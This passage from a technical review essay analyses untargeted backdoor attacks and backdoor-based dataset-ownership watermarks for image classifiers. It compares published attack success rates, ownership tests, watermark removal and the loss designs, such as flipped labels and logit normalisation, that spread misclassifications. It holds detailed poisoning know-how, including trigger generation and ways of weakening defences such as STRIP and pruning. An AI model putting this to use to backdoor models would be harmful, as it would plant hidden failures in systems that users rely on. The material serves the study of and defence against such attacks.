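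Spectral signatures did no better than chance. Activation clustering did about five times better than chance against UBW-P and twice as well as chance against UBW-C, so it is hard to say that it failed. The measure also leaves out how many of the poisoned images the defences removed, which a defender needs to know.

Other defences try to repair the trained network. After fine-tuning on a clean 10% of the training data, both attacks still succeeded more than 55% of the time. This was a mild test because Li and colleagues froze the convolutional layers, which leaves only the final layer of a ResNet-18 to retrain.

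They also pruned channels, the separate feature maps in a layer, from the last convolutional layer. Both success rates stayed above 50% even when pruning had severely reduced clean accuracy, but by then the network would misclassify many triggered images even without a backdoor. UBW-C's success rate rose for a while as they pruned more channels. Li and colleagues suggest that the attack works better once the network's normal functions are suppressed, but a simpler explanation is that the network was making more mistakes of every kind.

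Neural attention distillation, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the network to guide its repair, removed most of UBW-C's backdoor, cutting its ASR-A from 89.8% to 36.0%. Clean accuracy fell ten points to 77.1%, so ordinary mistakes could account for about 23 of the remaining 36 points. Against UBW-P, the same defence lowered clean accuracy to 68.0% and raised the attack's success rate to 99.4%.

### Repeated runs and later tests

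Li and colleagues published no error bars, citing limited time and computing resources. They also warn that UBW-C is "not very stable across different random seeds", the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the training images. Souri and colleagues reported a similar problem with Sleeper Agent, which succeeded on nearly all triggered images in some cases and very few in others, depending partly on the pair of classes. Small differences between the attacks in the 2022 tables are therefore weak evidence that one works better than another.

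Guo and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, reran the attacks and averaged the results over five runs. They kept the 10% poisoning rate but switched the network to VGG for CIFAR-10 and replaced the subset with Tiny-ImageNet.

| Success rate (%) | CIFAR-10, 2022 | CIFAR-10, 2023 | ImageNet subset, 2022 | Tiny-ImageNet, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBW-P | 92.30 | 84.52 | 82.00 | 84.09 |
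| UBW-C | 89.80 | 89.06 | 74.00 | 81.20 |
| Label-consistent | 96.00 | 99.98 | 30.00 | 41.76 |
| Sleeper Agent | 70.60 | 93.24 | 6.00 | 87.44 |

The results for UBW-P and UBW-C held up fairly well, but Sleeper Agent went from far behind UBW-C to ahead of it on both datasets, even though it succeeds only when the model predicts its target class. Souri and colleagues had reached 85% success with Sleeper Agent on CIFAR-10 using a tenth as many poisoned images, and 44% on the full ImageNet with 0.05% of the data poisoned. The 2022 paper's claim that UBW-C is "significantly better" than other clean-label attacks therefore seems due in large part to an unusually weak run of Sleeper Agent. In the 2023 runs, UBW-C also had the lowest clean accuracy of all the attacks, at 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and 51.8% on Tiny-ImageNet.

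The attacker also has to prepare UBW-C's data on a particular network, and the victim may use a different one. Li and colleagues prepared the data with ResNet-18 and trained three other networks on it. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 74 to 79% of the time against these networks, about 9 to 13 percentage points less than against ResNet-18.

*X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) reports a much lower success rate for UBW-P on chest X-rays, 22.45%, compared with 100% for BadNets. The networks it tested classify each of several medical findings as present or absent, so errors cannot be spread over multiple wrong classes. It also counted a success only when an image without a chosen finding was classified as having it, which is a test for targeted attacks that UBW-P was not designed to pass.

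## Are scattered errors harmless? The dataset-ownership debate

A dataset owner who plants a backdoor in the data to catch unauthorised users also plants it in the models that authorised users train. Li and colleagues hoped to make the backdoor harmless by scattering the model's errors across classes. Critics reply that a model that misclassifies images whenever the trigger is present is harmful whichever wrong labels it gives.

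### Catching a model that used the data

Many public image datasets may be used for teaching and research but not for commercial products. An owner who suspects that a model was trained on their dataset without permission can usually only query it through an online service that returns probabilities for each image. The owner cannot see how anyone trains a model, and encrypting the data would also shut out honest researchers. But the owner can alter some images before release so that models trained on them behave in a recognisable way. Researchers call the check for this behaviour dataset ownership verification.

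Earlier watermarks used targeted backdoors. Suppose the publisher of a traffic-sign dataset alters it so that models trained on it classify any sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. The publisher can then add the sticker to pictures of stop signs and check whether a company's model makes this mistake. But anyone else who learns about the sticker can put it on a real stop sign, knowing in advance how the company's cars will misread it. With an untargeted backdoor, the publisher can still check whether the sticker makes the model misclassify signs, but an outsider can't choose which wrong label the model gives.

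The trigger may not be hard to discover. In UBW-P, the version with random labels, the trigger square is visible in the public data. UBW-C keeps the square out of the dataset, but when an owner sends test images to a suspicious model, whoever runs the model can see the square in them.

### The ownership test

The owner takes an image $x$ with true class $y$ and makes a copy $x'$ with the trigger. If $f_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class, the trigger lowers it by

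$$d = f_y(x) - f_y(x')$$

The owner computes this drop for $m$ images and runs a paired t-test, which compares each image with its own copy. The null hypothesis is that the average drop equals a margin $\tau$, and the alternative is that it is larger. With $\bar d$ as the average drop and $s$ as the standard deviation of the drops, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d - \tau}{s/\sqrt{m}}$$

A large $t$ gives a small p-value, and the owner concludes that the model was trained on the protected data. Li and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.25 and used 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 30 for their ImageNet subset.

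For UBW-P on CIFAR-10, the average drop was 0.757 and the p-value was about $10^{-36}$. These figures imply that $s$ was about 0.25, which makes $t$ roughly 20.

The test does not measure which classes gain the probability that the true class loses. Dispersibility therefore does not affect the result, and a targeted backdoor would pass equally well on images from outside its target class.

A weak model may give the true class little probability even without the trigger, so the trigger can't lower it much and the test may miss a theft. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by using only images that the suspicious model classified correctly without the trigger. However, if the model gives the true class a probability of only 0.4 on such an image, that probability can drop by at most 0.4. In 2024, Du and colleagues still listed the failure to detect theft when the model is weak as an open problem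 for untargeted watermarks.

Li and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they queried a watermarked model with a different trigger from the one in its training data. In the other, they queried a clean model with the real trigger. The table gives the average drop, with the p-value in brackets.

| Watermark and dataset | Watermarked model, wrong trigger | Clean model, real trigger | Watermarked model, real trigger |
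|---|---|---|---|
| UBW-P, CIFAR-10 | −0.027 (1.00) | 0.002 (1.00) | 0.757 ($10^{-36}$) |
| UBW-P, ImageNet subset | 0.128 (0.97) | 0.024 (1.00) | 0.800 ($10^{-10}$) |
| UBW-C, CIFAR-10 | 0.187 (0.97) | 0.017 (1.00) | 0.612 ($10^{-14}$) |
| UBW-C, ImageNet subset | 0.059 (1.00) | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.484 (0.003) |

The test gave the right answer in all twelve cases at the usual 1% level. The weakest result, for UBW-C on the subset, would fail at the stricter 0.1% level.

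### What the margin does

The margin matters most for UBW-C, because an unrelated pattern also lowered the true class's probability. Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with smaller margins:

| Margin $\tau$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBW-C, wrong trigger | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| UBW-C, real trigger | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-24}$ | $10^{-22}$ | $10^{-19}$ | $10^{-16}$ | $10^{-14}$ |

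With a margin of 0.10 or less, the wrong trigger passes as proof of ownership. The model had been trained on the watermarked data, so the accusation would have been true, but a stranger with an unrelated pattern could have made the same claim. This did not happen with UBW-P or the clean model at any margin.

Li and colleagues blame the untargeted design, and they are probably right. A model that wasn't trained on the watermarked dataset may well misclassify pictures partly covered by a square, but it will rarely keep predicting one particular class. A fixed target therefore provides evidence that an untargeted watermark lacks, and the margin has to compensate for this.

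Testing more images does not solve this. The p-value for UBW-C with the real trigger fell from about $10^{-3}$ with 20 images to $10^{-16}$ with 120, because $t$ grows with the square root of $m$. But if an innocent model had an average drop of 0.35, more images would only strengthen the false accusation.

For the same reason, $10^{-36}$ shows only that this model's average drop is almost certainly above 0.25. It is not the probability that the model is innocent. Estimating how often innocent models have such a drop would require tests on many of them, and the 2022 experiments had few controls.

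Zhu, Han and Yang (2025), in *HoneyImage*, trained five pairs of models for each setting, one with the protected data and one without. They judged images one at a time and measured how well the results separated the two models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set of skin-lesion photographs with seven classes, the watermark with random labels scored as follows:

| Suspicious network | Untargeted watermark | BadNets (targeted) |
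|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2 | 0.758 | 0.845 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.481 | 0.900 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.408 | 0.734 |
| VGG-11 | 0.918 | 0.999 |

A test that pools 100 images should do better than a test on one image at a time, but pooling does not help when the score is below 0.5. Zhu, Han and Yang found that DenseNet-121 classified only 1.2% of the triggered images correctly, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the network may resist backdoors. Those images had been in its training data with random labels, so it may have memorised the wrong labels without learning a general response to the trigger.

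### What scattering takes away from an attacker

Li and colleagues write that their watermark cannot steer predictions deterministically "and therefore is harmless". Elsewhere in the paper they use the weaker phrases "mostly harmless" and "minor threats", which are easier to defend.

Scattering errors can reduce harm when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that reading a stop sign as a speed limit does 10 units of damage and reading it as a warning sign does 4. Errors split evenly between the two do 7 units on average, while an attacker who can choose the target can do 10. Scattering therefore does less damage than the worst targeted backdoor, but more than one that targets "warning". With only two classes, scattering offers no protection because each image has only one possible wrong label.

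Many attackers do not need a particular wrong answer. Someone who wants to enter a building as a named employee needs a face recognition system to output that name, but any wrong name will do for someone avoiding a watch list. The yellow square in the 2017 traffic-sign experiment left the network almost unable to recognise a stop sign, which is dangerous whatever the network outputs instead.

Someone who can query the model can also predict its errors. The same image always gets the same class, so an attacker can try several triggered photographs in advance and keep one that produces the wanted class. If the errors are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, this takes nine photographs on average, and 26 are enough for a 95% chance. With 49 wrong classes, the numbers are 49 and 146. Real errors are less evenly spread, so some classes would turn up sooner and others perhaps never. Li and colleagues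 did not test such a search.

The search is useful to an attacker who can choose which file to upload, for example to a content filter. It is much less useful against a camera on a moving car, where every frame is a new, untested image. A targeted backdoor needs no search in either case.

### A measure of harm, and a watermark without a backdoor

In *Domain Watermark*, Guo and colleagues argue that backdoor watermarks "can never achieve truly harmless verification". The owner recognises a stolen dataset by the mistakes it causes, so removing the mistakes would also remove the evidence. They define the harmful degree of a watermark as the share of verification images $\hat x_i$ that the watermarked model $\hat C$ gets wrong:

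$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat C(\hat x_i) \ne y_i\big]$$

The relative degree $\hat H$ subtracts the share of these images that a model trained on the unprotected data gets wrong. It is negative if the watermark makes the model better at classifying them.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10, $H$ | CIFAR-10, $\hat H$ | Tiny-ImageNet, $H$ | Tiny-ImageNet, $\hat H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
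| UBW-P | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| UBW-C | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Domain watermark | 0.10 | −0.77 | 0.42 | −0.52 |

For an untargeted backdoor, $H$ equals the attack success rate. UBW-P scores lower than BadNets because it works less often, and a version that always worked would score 1.00 however widely it scattered its errors. Using $H$ to compare harm therefore assumes the answer to the question in dispute, because the score is no lower when an attacker cannot choose the class. Guo and colleagues briefly concede that random errors could be less harmful. $H$ is a good measure of the harm to an ordinary user, whose model fails when the trigger appears.

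Their alternative identifies a watermarked model by its correct answers instead of its errors. They train a small convolutional network to alter pictures so that the objects stay the same but clean models find them very hard to classify. Clean models get only 13% of these pictures right on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Tiny-ImageNet. Guo and colleagues then make faint changes to a tenth of the training images, leaving the labels correct, so that models trained on them learn to classify the hard pictures. These watermarked models get 90% right on CIFAR-10 and 58% on Tiny-ImageNet.

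The ownership test is also reversed, so a small drop in the true class's probability is now evidence of theft. On CIFAR-10, the probability fell by an average of 0.80 for a clean model and 0.04 for a watermarked one, with a p-value of $10^{-54}$. On Tiny-ImageNet, the drops were 0.67 and 0.10, with a p-value of $10^{-6}$.

An outsider who learns the secret of this watermark gains nothing, since the hard pictures make the model give right answers. However, a model that never used the protected dataset but had learned from far more varied images might also classify the hard pictures correctly, and so be wrongly identified as having used it. The watermark also works less well on difficult datasets, because a model that often fails on ordinary images will also fail on the hard ones. Guo and colleagues call this an unavoidable sacrifice.

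*HoneyImage* avoids triggers in another way. Zhu, Han and Yang choose training images that are already hard to learn, change each pixel value by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, and keep the labels. A model trained on these images has a much lower loss on them than one trained without them. On the skin-lesion photographs, the method averaged 0.947 over the four networks, against 0.641 for the untargeted watermark and 0.870 for BadNets. The models also classified 98% of the altered images correctly.

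### Ownership research in 2025 and 2026

Most later work agrees with Guo and colleagues that backdoor watermarks are harmful. The survey *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) states that backdoor watermarking inherently introduces misclassifications. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) adds that backdoors work against robustness. A robust model should hardly react to a small added pattern, whereas the owner needs it to react strongly. The paper also says that earlier research had shown backdoor watermarks to be harmful, but it appears to mean *Domain Watermark*, so this is not independent evidence.

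Some researchers have kept the fixed target. In 2026, Kulkarni and colleagues used the 2022 probability test for their medical watermark but directed the model's errors to a chosen class. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026), on models that learn from unlabelled images, also has the owner pick a target class. Both choices fit Du and colleagues' finding that targeted watermarks kept working in every scenario they tested, including training with enough privacy noise to make the model much worse.

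A watermark must also survive a thief's attempts to remove it. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that earlier tests used weak removal methods and gave owners a false sense of security. Their method defeated all eleven ownership techniques they tested it against. They counted a backdoor watermark as detected if its success rate was above 30%.

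| Success rate before and after removal (%) | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 → 1.4 | 99.0 → 1.5 |
| Untargeted watermark | 95.5 → 1.7 | 75.6 → 4.6 |

Removing the untargeted watermark lowered the clean accuracy of the thief's model by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. The attack success rates left after removal must exclude ordinary mistakes, because the models misclassify a larger share of clean images than those rates. Scattering the errors gave no useful protection against removal, but the harmless alternative, the domain watermark, did no better. Its p-value on CIFAR-10 rose from about $10^{-22}$ to 1.00.

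A thief who can remove the backdoor gets a model that no longer responds to the trigger, but a licensed user who trains on the data in the ordinary way keeps the flaw. Zhu, Liang and colleagues say untargeted watermarks better resist some defences, but they too object that backdoors leave "harmful shortcuts" in authorised users' models.

### The attackers' complaint

Wu and Zhang, who design untargeted backdoors as attacks, have a different objection. They call a purely untargeted backdoor "self-weakening" because a backdoor's power comes from the attacker's control over the result. They add that entirely random errors might be too chaotic for an attacker's purposes.

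This supports Li and colleagues on the point that matters most to them, since it treats the loss of control as a real disadvantage for the attacker. Wu and Zhang had a reason to stress that disadvantage, because their own attack is meant to reduce it. But a weaker attack is not necessarily harmless, and Wu and Zhang still count an attack as successful when the model gives a triggered image any wrong class within the range they allow.

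Their remedy is to keep the errors random but confine them to classes the attacker selects. With three equally likely classes, an attacker would get a particular one a third of the time without any search, and could leave out every class that does little damage when predicted by mistake. In the stop-sign example, dropping "warning" from the list would raise the average damage from 7 back to 10.

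## Training the errors to spread, 2024 and 2025

In 2022, Li and colleagues could only alter images and hope that the victim's training would scatter the errors. Two attacks published in 2024 and 2025 let the attacker control training and include scattered errors as a goal in the loss function, but the 2024 attack apparently failed to scatter its errors.

### Pushing images off their true class

Xue and colleagues call their 2024 attack UBA, for "untargeted backdoor attack". An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds an image from it, computes a trigger from each image and adds it, so every image gets a different one. They train the autoencoder together with the classifier, using an "evasion loss" meant to make the classifier give triggered images random wrong labels.

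They report these attack success rates. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs, and VGG-16 is an older image network than ResNet-18.

| Success rate (%) | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.48 | 91.27 | 90.83 |
| VGG-16 | 89.72 | – | 97.78 |

These rates would be just as high if the classifier labeled every triggered automobile a frog. Varying the trigger from image to image doesn't guarantee that the errors will spread across classes, since a classifier can respond to many different triggers with the same class. This problem doesn't arise in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022), because the attack makes a detector miss any object with the trigger rather than assign it a wrong class.

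### Where the errors went

In 2025, Wu and Zhang tested UBA again. Of 1,000 triggered test images from class 1, the network assigned 890 to class 6. Even if the other 110 were spread evenly over the remaining nine classes, the entropy of the predictions for class 1 would be 0.588, about a quarter of the maximum for ten classes. UBW-C, which alters only the training data, had reached 1.264 on CIFAR-10.

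Wu co-wrote both papers and is unlikely to have misunderstood the older method, but the result also makes the newer attack look better. Wu and Zhang show the count for only one true class, so the errors on other classes may have been less concentrated.

Wu and Zhang explain the collapse as a shortcut: the loss pushes a triggered image away from its true class, and the network satisfies it by moving the image to the "closest alternative class". The class numbers make this doubtful if "closest" means most similar in appearance. Wu and Zhang do not name the dataset, but ten classes and 1,000 test images of one class fit CIFAR-10, where class 1 is automobile and class 6 is frog. An automobile looks much more like a truck, which is also a CIFAR-10 class, than like a frog.

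### Why one wrong class pulls ahead

The slopes of the loss give a better explanation, and it doesn't require the winning class to resemble the true one. Wu and Zhang describe the evasion loss as a modified cross-entropy. The simplest loss of that kind reverses the sign of the usual one:

$$L_{evade} = \ln p_y$$

Its slope is $1 - p_y$ for the true class's logit and $-p_i$ for the logit of each wrong class $i$. A training step moves against the slope, so it lowers the true class's logit and raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability, with the largest increase for the most probable wrong class.

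Suppose a network with four classes gives a triggered cat image 40% for "cat", 30% for "dog", 20% for "frog" and 10% for "truck". To keep the arithmetic simple, let each step change the logits directly by the full size of the slope. The first step lowers the cat logit by 0.6 and raises the others by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Repeating this gives:

| Steps with the evasion loss | Cat | Dog | Frog | Truck |
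|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 22.4% | 41.4% | 24.9% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 63.9% | 25.2% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 83.6% | 13.1% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The image counts as a successful attack after one step, and after three steps the true class has almost no probability left. Most of the collapse happens after that, because the loss $\ln p_y$ has no lower limit and training keeps pushing, mainly toward "dog".

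The formula of the evasion loss makes little difference here. The slope of $p_y$ with respect to a wrong logit is $-p_y p_i$, so any loss that depends only on $p_y$ raises the wrong logits in the same proportions. For small steps, a different formula changes only how fast the network moves along the path in the table. A loss that fades as $p_y$ approaches zero might leave the image at 64% for "dog" instead of 99.8%, but the prediction would still be "dog". Changing the path would require a term that distinguishes between the wrong classes.

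Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes the same behaviour in language models. When training penalises an unwanted answer, most of the probability removed from it goes to whichever answer was already most likely. Ren calls this the squeezing effect.

The example follows a single image, so it doesn't explain why the re-test found 890 images in the same class. The reason is probably that the images share the network's weights. Suppose 60 of 100 triggered cat images lean slightly towards "dog" and 40 towards "frog". If each image's logits could be adjusted separately, the evasion loss would turn these into 60 confident "dog" answers and 40 confident "frog" answers, which is a fair amount of spread. But training adjusts the same weights for all 100 images, which also have similar triggers. The combined updates favour "dog", so the network becomes more likely to answer "dog"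 in general, until it gives that answer even for the 40 images that leaned towards "frog".

### Flipping the labels

Wu and Zhang call their own attack CUBA, and it differs from UBA mainly in the loss. The ordinary label for an image of a cat is a list with a 1 for "cat" and a 0 for every other class, which is known as one-hot encoding. CUBA swaps the zeros and ones for triggered images, so that every class except the true one has a 1. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the loss becomes

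$$L_{flip} = -\sum_{t \ne y} \ln p_t$$

The slope is $(K-1)p_y$ for the true logit and $(K-1)p_i - 1$ for a wrong one. A wrong class's logit therefore rises if its probability is below $1/(K-1)$ and falls if it is above, while the true class's logit always falls. For the same cat image, the first step changes the logits by −1.2 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog", 0.4 for "frog" and 0.7 for "truck", so this time the least probable class gains the most.

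| Steps with flipped labels | Cat | Dog | Frog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 31.3% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.1% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 32.6% | 32.6% | 32.6% |

After three steps, the wrong classes have nearly equal probabilities. The true class's probability falls more slowly than under the evasion loss, because its slope shrinks as the probability does. The loss cannot fall below $(K-1)\ln(K-1)$, or 3.296 with four classes, and it approaches that value only as the probability of "cat" approaches zero and those of the other three classes approach a third each.

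This loss is closely related to the random target attack of 2017. If an attacker draws a wrong label at random and uses ordinary cross-entropy, the average loss over all possible draws is $L_{flip}$ divided by $K-1$. The random flipping in *BadBone* has the same average. However, CUBA leaves no single random label to memorise, because every triggered cat has the same label, which contains all the wrong classes.

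### What logit normalisation adds

CUBA also normalises the logits of triggered images before computing the loss. Wei, Xie and colleagues described this method in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022). They wanted networks to be less confident about images unlike anything in their training data. They point out that a network that already classifies a training image correctly can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss just by making the logits larger, which increases its confidence.

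Normalisation removes that option. It divides the logits by their length $\lVert z\rVert = \sqrt{z_1^2 + \dots + z_K^2}$ and by a constant $\tau$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

For the photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, doubling the logits raised the softmax probability of "cat" from 84% to 98%. With normalisation and $\tau = 1$, the probability is 52% before and after doubling.

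Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with this loss. Its logits on ordinary test images had an average length of 1.48, compared with 12.80 for a network trained with plain cross-entropy, and its accuracy was nearly the same (94.69% against 94.75%). On pictures of house numbers, which neither network had seen in training, the average lengths were 0.49 and 10.91.

Wu and Zhang put the flipped labels into this formula:

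$$L_{LNF} = -\sum_{t\ne y} \ln \tilde p_t$$

They argue that a backdoored network is overconfident about triggered images, and that an untargeted attack must correct this to succeed. How strongly the formula limits confidence depends on $\tau$. With four classes, the limits are:

| Temperature $\tau$ | Highest $\tilde p$ for any one class | $\tilde p$ of the true class when $L_{LNF}$ is lowest |
|---|---|---|
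| 1 | 51.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 77.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.997% | 0.0003% |
| 0.04 | over 99.9999% | under 0.0001% |

Wei and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.04 on CIFAR-10, since a high temperature raises the lowest possible loss and makes training harder. At 0.04 the formula allows almost any confidence, so its benefit comes from removing the reward for longer logit vectors. Wu and Zhang give no value for $\tau$, so it is hard to know whether CUBA relies on this effect or on limiting confidence.

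The finished network's confidence may also be higher than the normalised probabilities, because the network normally applies softmax to the raw logits. CUBA normalises the logits only in the loss for triggered images. Clean images keep the plain cross-entropy loss, which still encourages long logit vectors, and triggered images pass through the same weights.

I expect the flipped labels to contribute most to preventing the collapse, because they already penalise a confident wrong answer heavily, with or without normalisation. Normalisation alone might not prevent it at all. With four classes and $\tau = 0.04$, the evasion loss could fall to about −35.4 if the model assigned a triggered cat image to one wrong class, but only to −30.0 if it divided the probability evenly among the three wrong classes.

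Wu and Zhang did not test either part on its own. Their re-test shows that an evasion loss can collapse, but this is not enough to establish their stronger conclusion that modifying the cross-entropy cannot work unless overconfidence is also addressed.

### The trigger and the joint loss

CUBA generates its trigger with a U-Net, a network that outputs an image the same size as its input. The U-Net shrinks the image through a series of layers and then enlarges it again, passing fine detail directly from the early layers to the late ones. For each training batch, it makes a triggered copy of every image, and the classifier processes both versions. Half of the images in training therefore carry a trigger, compared with 10% in the 2022 experiments.

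Wu and Zhang train both networks together on a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L_{total} = \alpha L_{MSE} + \beta L_{CE} + \gamma L_{LNF}$$

$L_{MSE}$ is the mean squared difference between an image and its triggered copy, $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on clean images, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 1, 1 and 5. The first term makes the attack stealthy, the second protects clean accuracy, and the third must produce both the wrong answers and their spread.

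The backdoor loss has more influence on training than the loss weights alone indicate, because $L_{LNF}$ sums a term for every wrong class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this sum is nine times the average loss for a single random wrong label. Multiplying by $\gamma = 5$ raises the factor to 45, and with 100 classes it would be 495.

This sum does not guarantee stealthiness. When Wu and Zhang describe backdoor attacks in general, they cap the change to any pixel value, but CUBA's loss only penalizes large changes. A more visible trigger that adds 0.01 to $L_{MSE}$ still lowers the total loss if it reduces $L_{LNF}$ by more than 0.002. The mean squared error can also stay low when a few pixels change a lot.

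The attacker has to run the U-Net on each image before submitting it. That is easy with an uploaded file, but unlike the yellow square of 2017, the result is not a fixed pattern that someone could print and stick on a road sign.

### Full range and narrow range

The full-range version of CUBA allows every class except the true one. The narrow-range version allows only a set $S$ that the attacker chooses, and Wu and Zhang tested sets of five and two classes. They first describe the set as classes in the "vicinity" of the true class, without specifying the metric or relationship, and later as a subset that the attacker selects. The set must depend partly on the true class, because it must exclude that class.

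Their formula for the narrow-range loss contains a mistake. It multiplies each term of the sum by an indicator that equals 1 if $y \in S$ and 0 otherwise. But $y$ is the true class, which is never in $S$, so every term is zero and the network would learn nothing about triggered images. The indicator should test the class $t$ that the sum runs over:

$$L_{narrow} = -\sum_{t=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[t\in S]\,\ln \tilde p_t$$

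Without normalisation, the slope of the corrected loss is $|S|\,p_i - 1$ for a class in the set and $|S|\,p_i$ for any other, where $|S|$ is the number of classes in the set. If the attacker allows only "frog" and "truck" for the cat image, the first step changes the logits by −0.8 for "cat", −0.6 for "dog", 0.6 for "frog" and 0.8 for "truck". The logit for "dog" now falls along with that of the true class, although "dog" started as the leading wrong answer.

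Narrowing the range of allowed classes limits how widely the errors can spread. With two allowed classes, the entropy within a true class cannot exceed 0.693 if the attack always succeeds.

### Even probabilities, one prediction

The flipped loss evens out the class probabilities for each image, but this does not guarantee that predictions differ between images. In the four-class example, the network predicts "dog" after each of the first ten steps under both the flipped loss and the evasion loss. With small steps, the flipped loss shrinks the lead of one wrong class over another but never reverses it.

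As with $D_s$, the loss barely changes when the network gives the same class a tiny lead on every image. If the network gave every triggered cat 33.4% for "dog" and 33.3% each for "frog" and "truck", it would classify all the cats as dogs, but the unnormalised loss would be only 0.000003 above its minimum.

Shared weights make this outcome less likely than it sounds. Across the 100 cat images that the model tends to classify as "dog" or "frog", the flipped loss weakens any general preference for "dog", because the images' effects on the weights add up. The model's tendencies on individual images are harder to remove, since they point in different directions. Once the general preference is small enough, these individual tendencies determine the predictions, which can then scatter.

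Nearly even probabilities are also easy to notice. With ten classes, the full-range loss pushes the probability of each wrong class towards 11.1% on triggered images, while the ordinary loss pushes predictions on clean images towards high confidence. The uncertainty on triggered images helps the attacker against STRIP, but a service that sends uncertain predictions to a person for review could catch many of these images even if its operators know nothing about backdoors.

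An attacker who controls training could instead reward the difference between the two 2022 measures, $D_c - D_s$. This difference is large only when the network's predictions for images of the same class are confident and spread across different classes. That confidence could make the triggered images easier for STRIP to detect.

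## How the 2025 attack scored, and what its score measures

Wu and Zhang tested CUBA on MNIST, GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. They trained the full-range version on each dataset, along with narrow-range versions with five and two allowed classes. They measured spread with a new dispersibility score (DS), which reaches 100% when the successful attacks are spread evenly across all the target classes.

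| Dataset | Allowed classes | ASR (%) | DS (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy, honest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | all wrong ones | 99.99 | 90.74 | 99.45 | 99.58 |
| | 5 | 99.98 | 91.59 | 99.54 | |
| | 2 | 99.96 | 93.43 | 99.53 | |
| GTSRB | all wrong ones | 99.94 | 98.52 | 98.36 | 98.69 |
| | 5 | 99.86 | 98.97 | 98.41 | |
| | 2 | 99.89 | 99.13 | 98.43 | |
| CIFAR-10 | all wrong ones | 99.79 | 92.70 | 93.49 | 93.91 |
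| | 5 | 99.77 | 95.81 | 93.66 | |
| | 2 | 99.71 | 98.39 | 93.87 | |
| CIFAR-100 | all wrong ones | 98.84 | 97.06 | 74.60 | 74.98 |
| | 5 | 98.71 | 97.59 | 74.67 | |
| | 2 | 97.68 | 97.61 | 74.64 | |

These results leave little doubt that the attack is effective. The backdoor lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.42 points, whereas UBW-P, which only alters training data, lowered it by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 in Li and colleagues' tests. An attacker who controls training should do better, so the gap doesn't show that CUBA is better designed. Ordinary errors barely inflate the success rates. The full-range CIFAR-100 model misclassifies a quarter of clean images, but even if all of those stay wrong with the trigger, the backdoor must still make the model misclassify 98.4% of the rest.

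The full-range version has the highest success rate on every dataset, but its success criterion is also the easiest to meet. Any wrong class counts as a success, while a narrow-range attack succeeds only if the model predicts a class in the allowed set.

Wu and Zhang give no comparable number for stealthiness. They print sample images next to their triggered copies but report neither an image distance nor a test with people. Nguyen and Tran (2021) ran a test with people in *WaNet*, whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole picture. They explained the attack to 40 people, then asked them to sort a mix of 25 triggered traffic signs and the 25 originals. People took 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine, compared with at most 8.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger and the 50% expected from guessing.

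### A score that starts at 70%

Let $M$ be the number of target classes and $p_j$ the share of the successful attacks that end in class $j$. The score is

$$DS = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(p_j - \frac{1}{M}\right)^2}$$

The square root is the typical gap between a class's actual share and an equal share. It is zero for a perfectly even spread. In the worst case, every attack ends in the same class. That class's share is then $1 - 1/M$ too high and each of the other $M-1$ shares is $1/M$ too low, so the squared gaps add up to

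$$\frac{(M-1)^2}{M^2} + \frac{M-1}{M^2} = \frac{M-1}{M}$$

Dividing by $M$ and taking the root gives the lowest possible score:

$$DS_{min} = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{M}$$

This floor is 0.5 for two classes, 0.6 for five, 0.7 for ten, 0.849 for the 43 classes of GTSRB and 0.90 for 100. An attack that causes every CIFAR-100 image to be labeled "apple" would therefore score 0.90.

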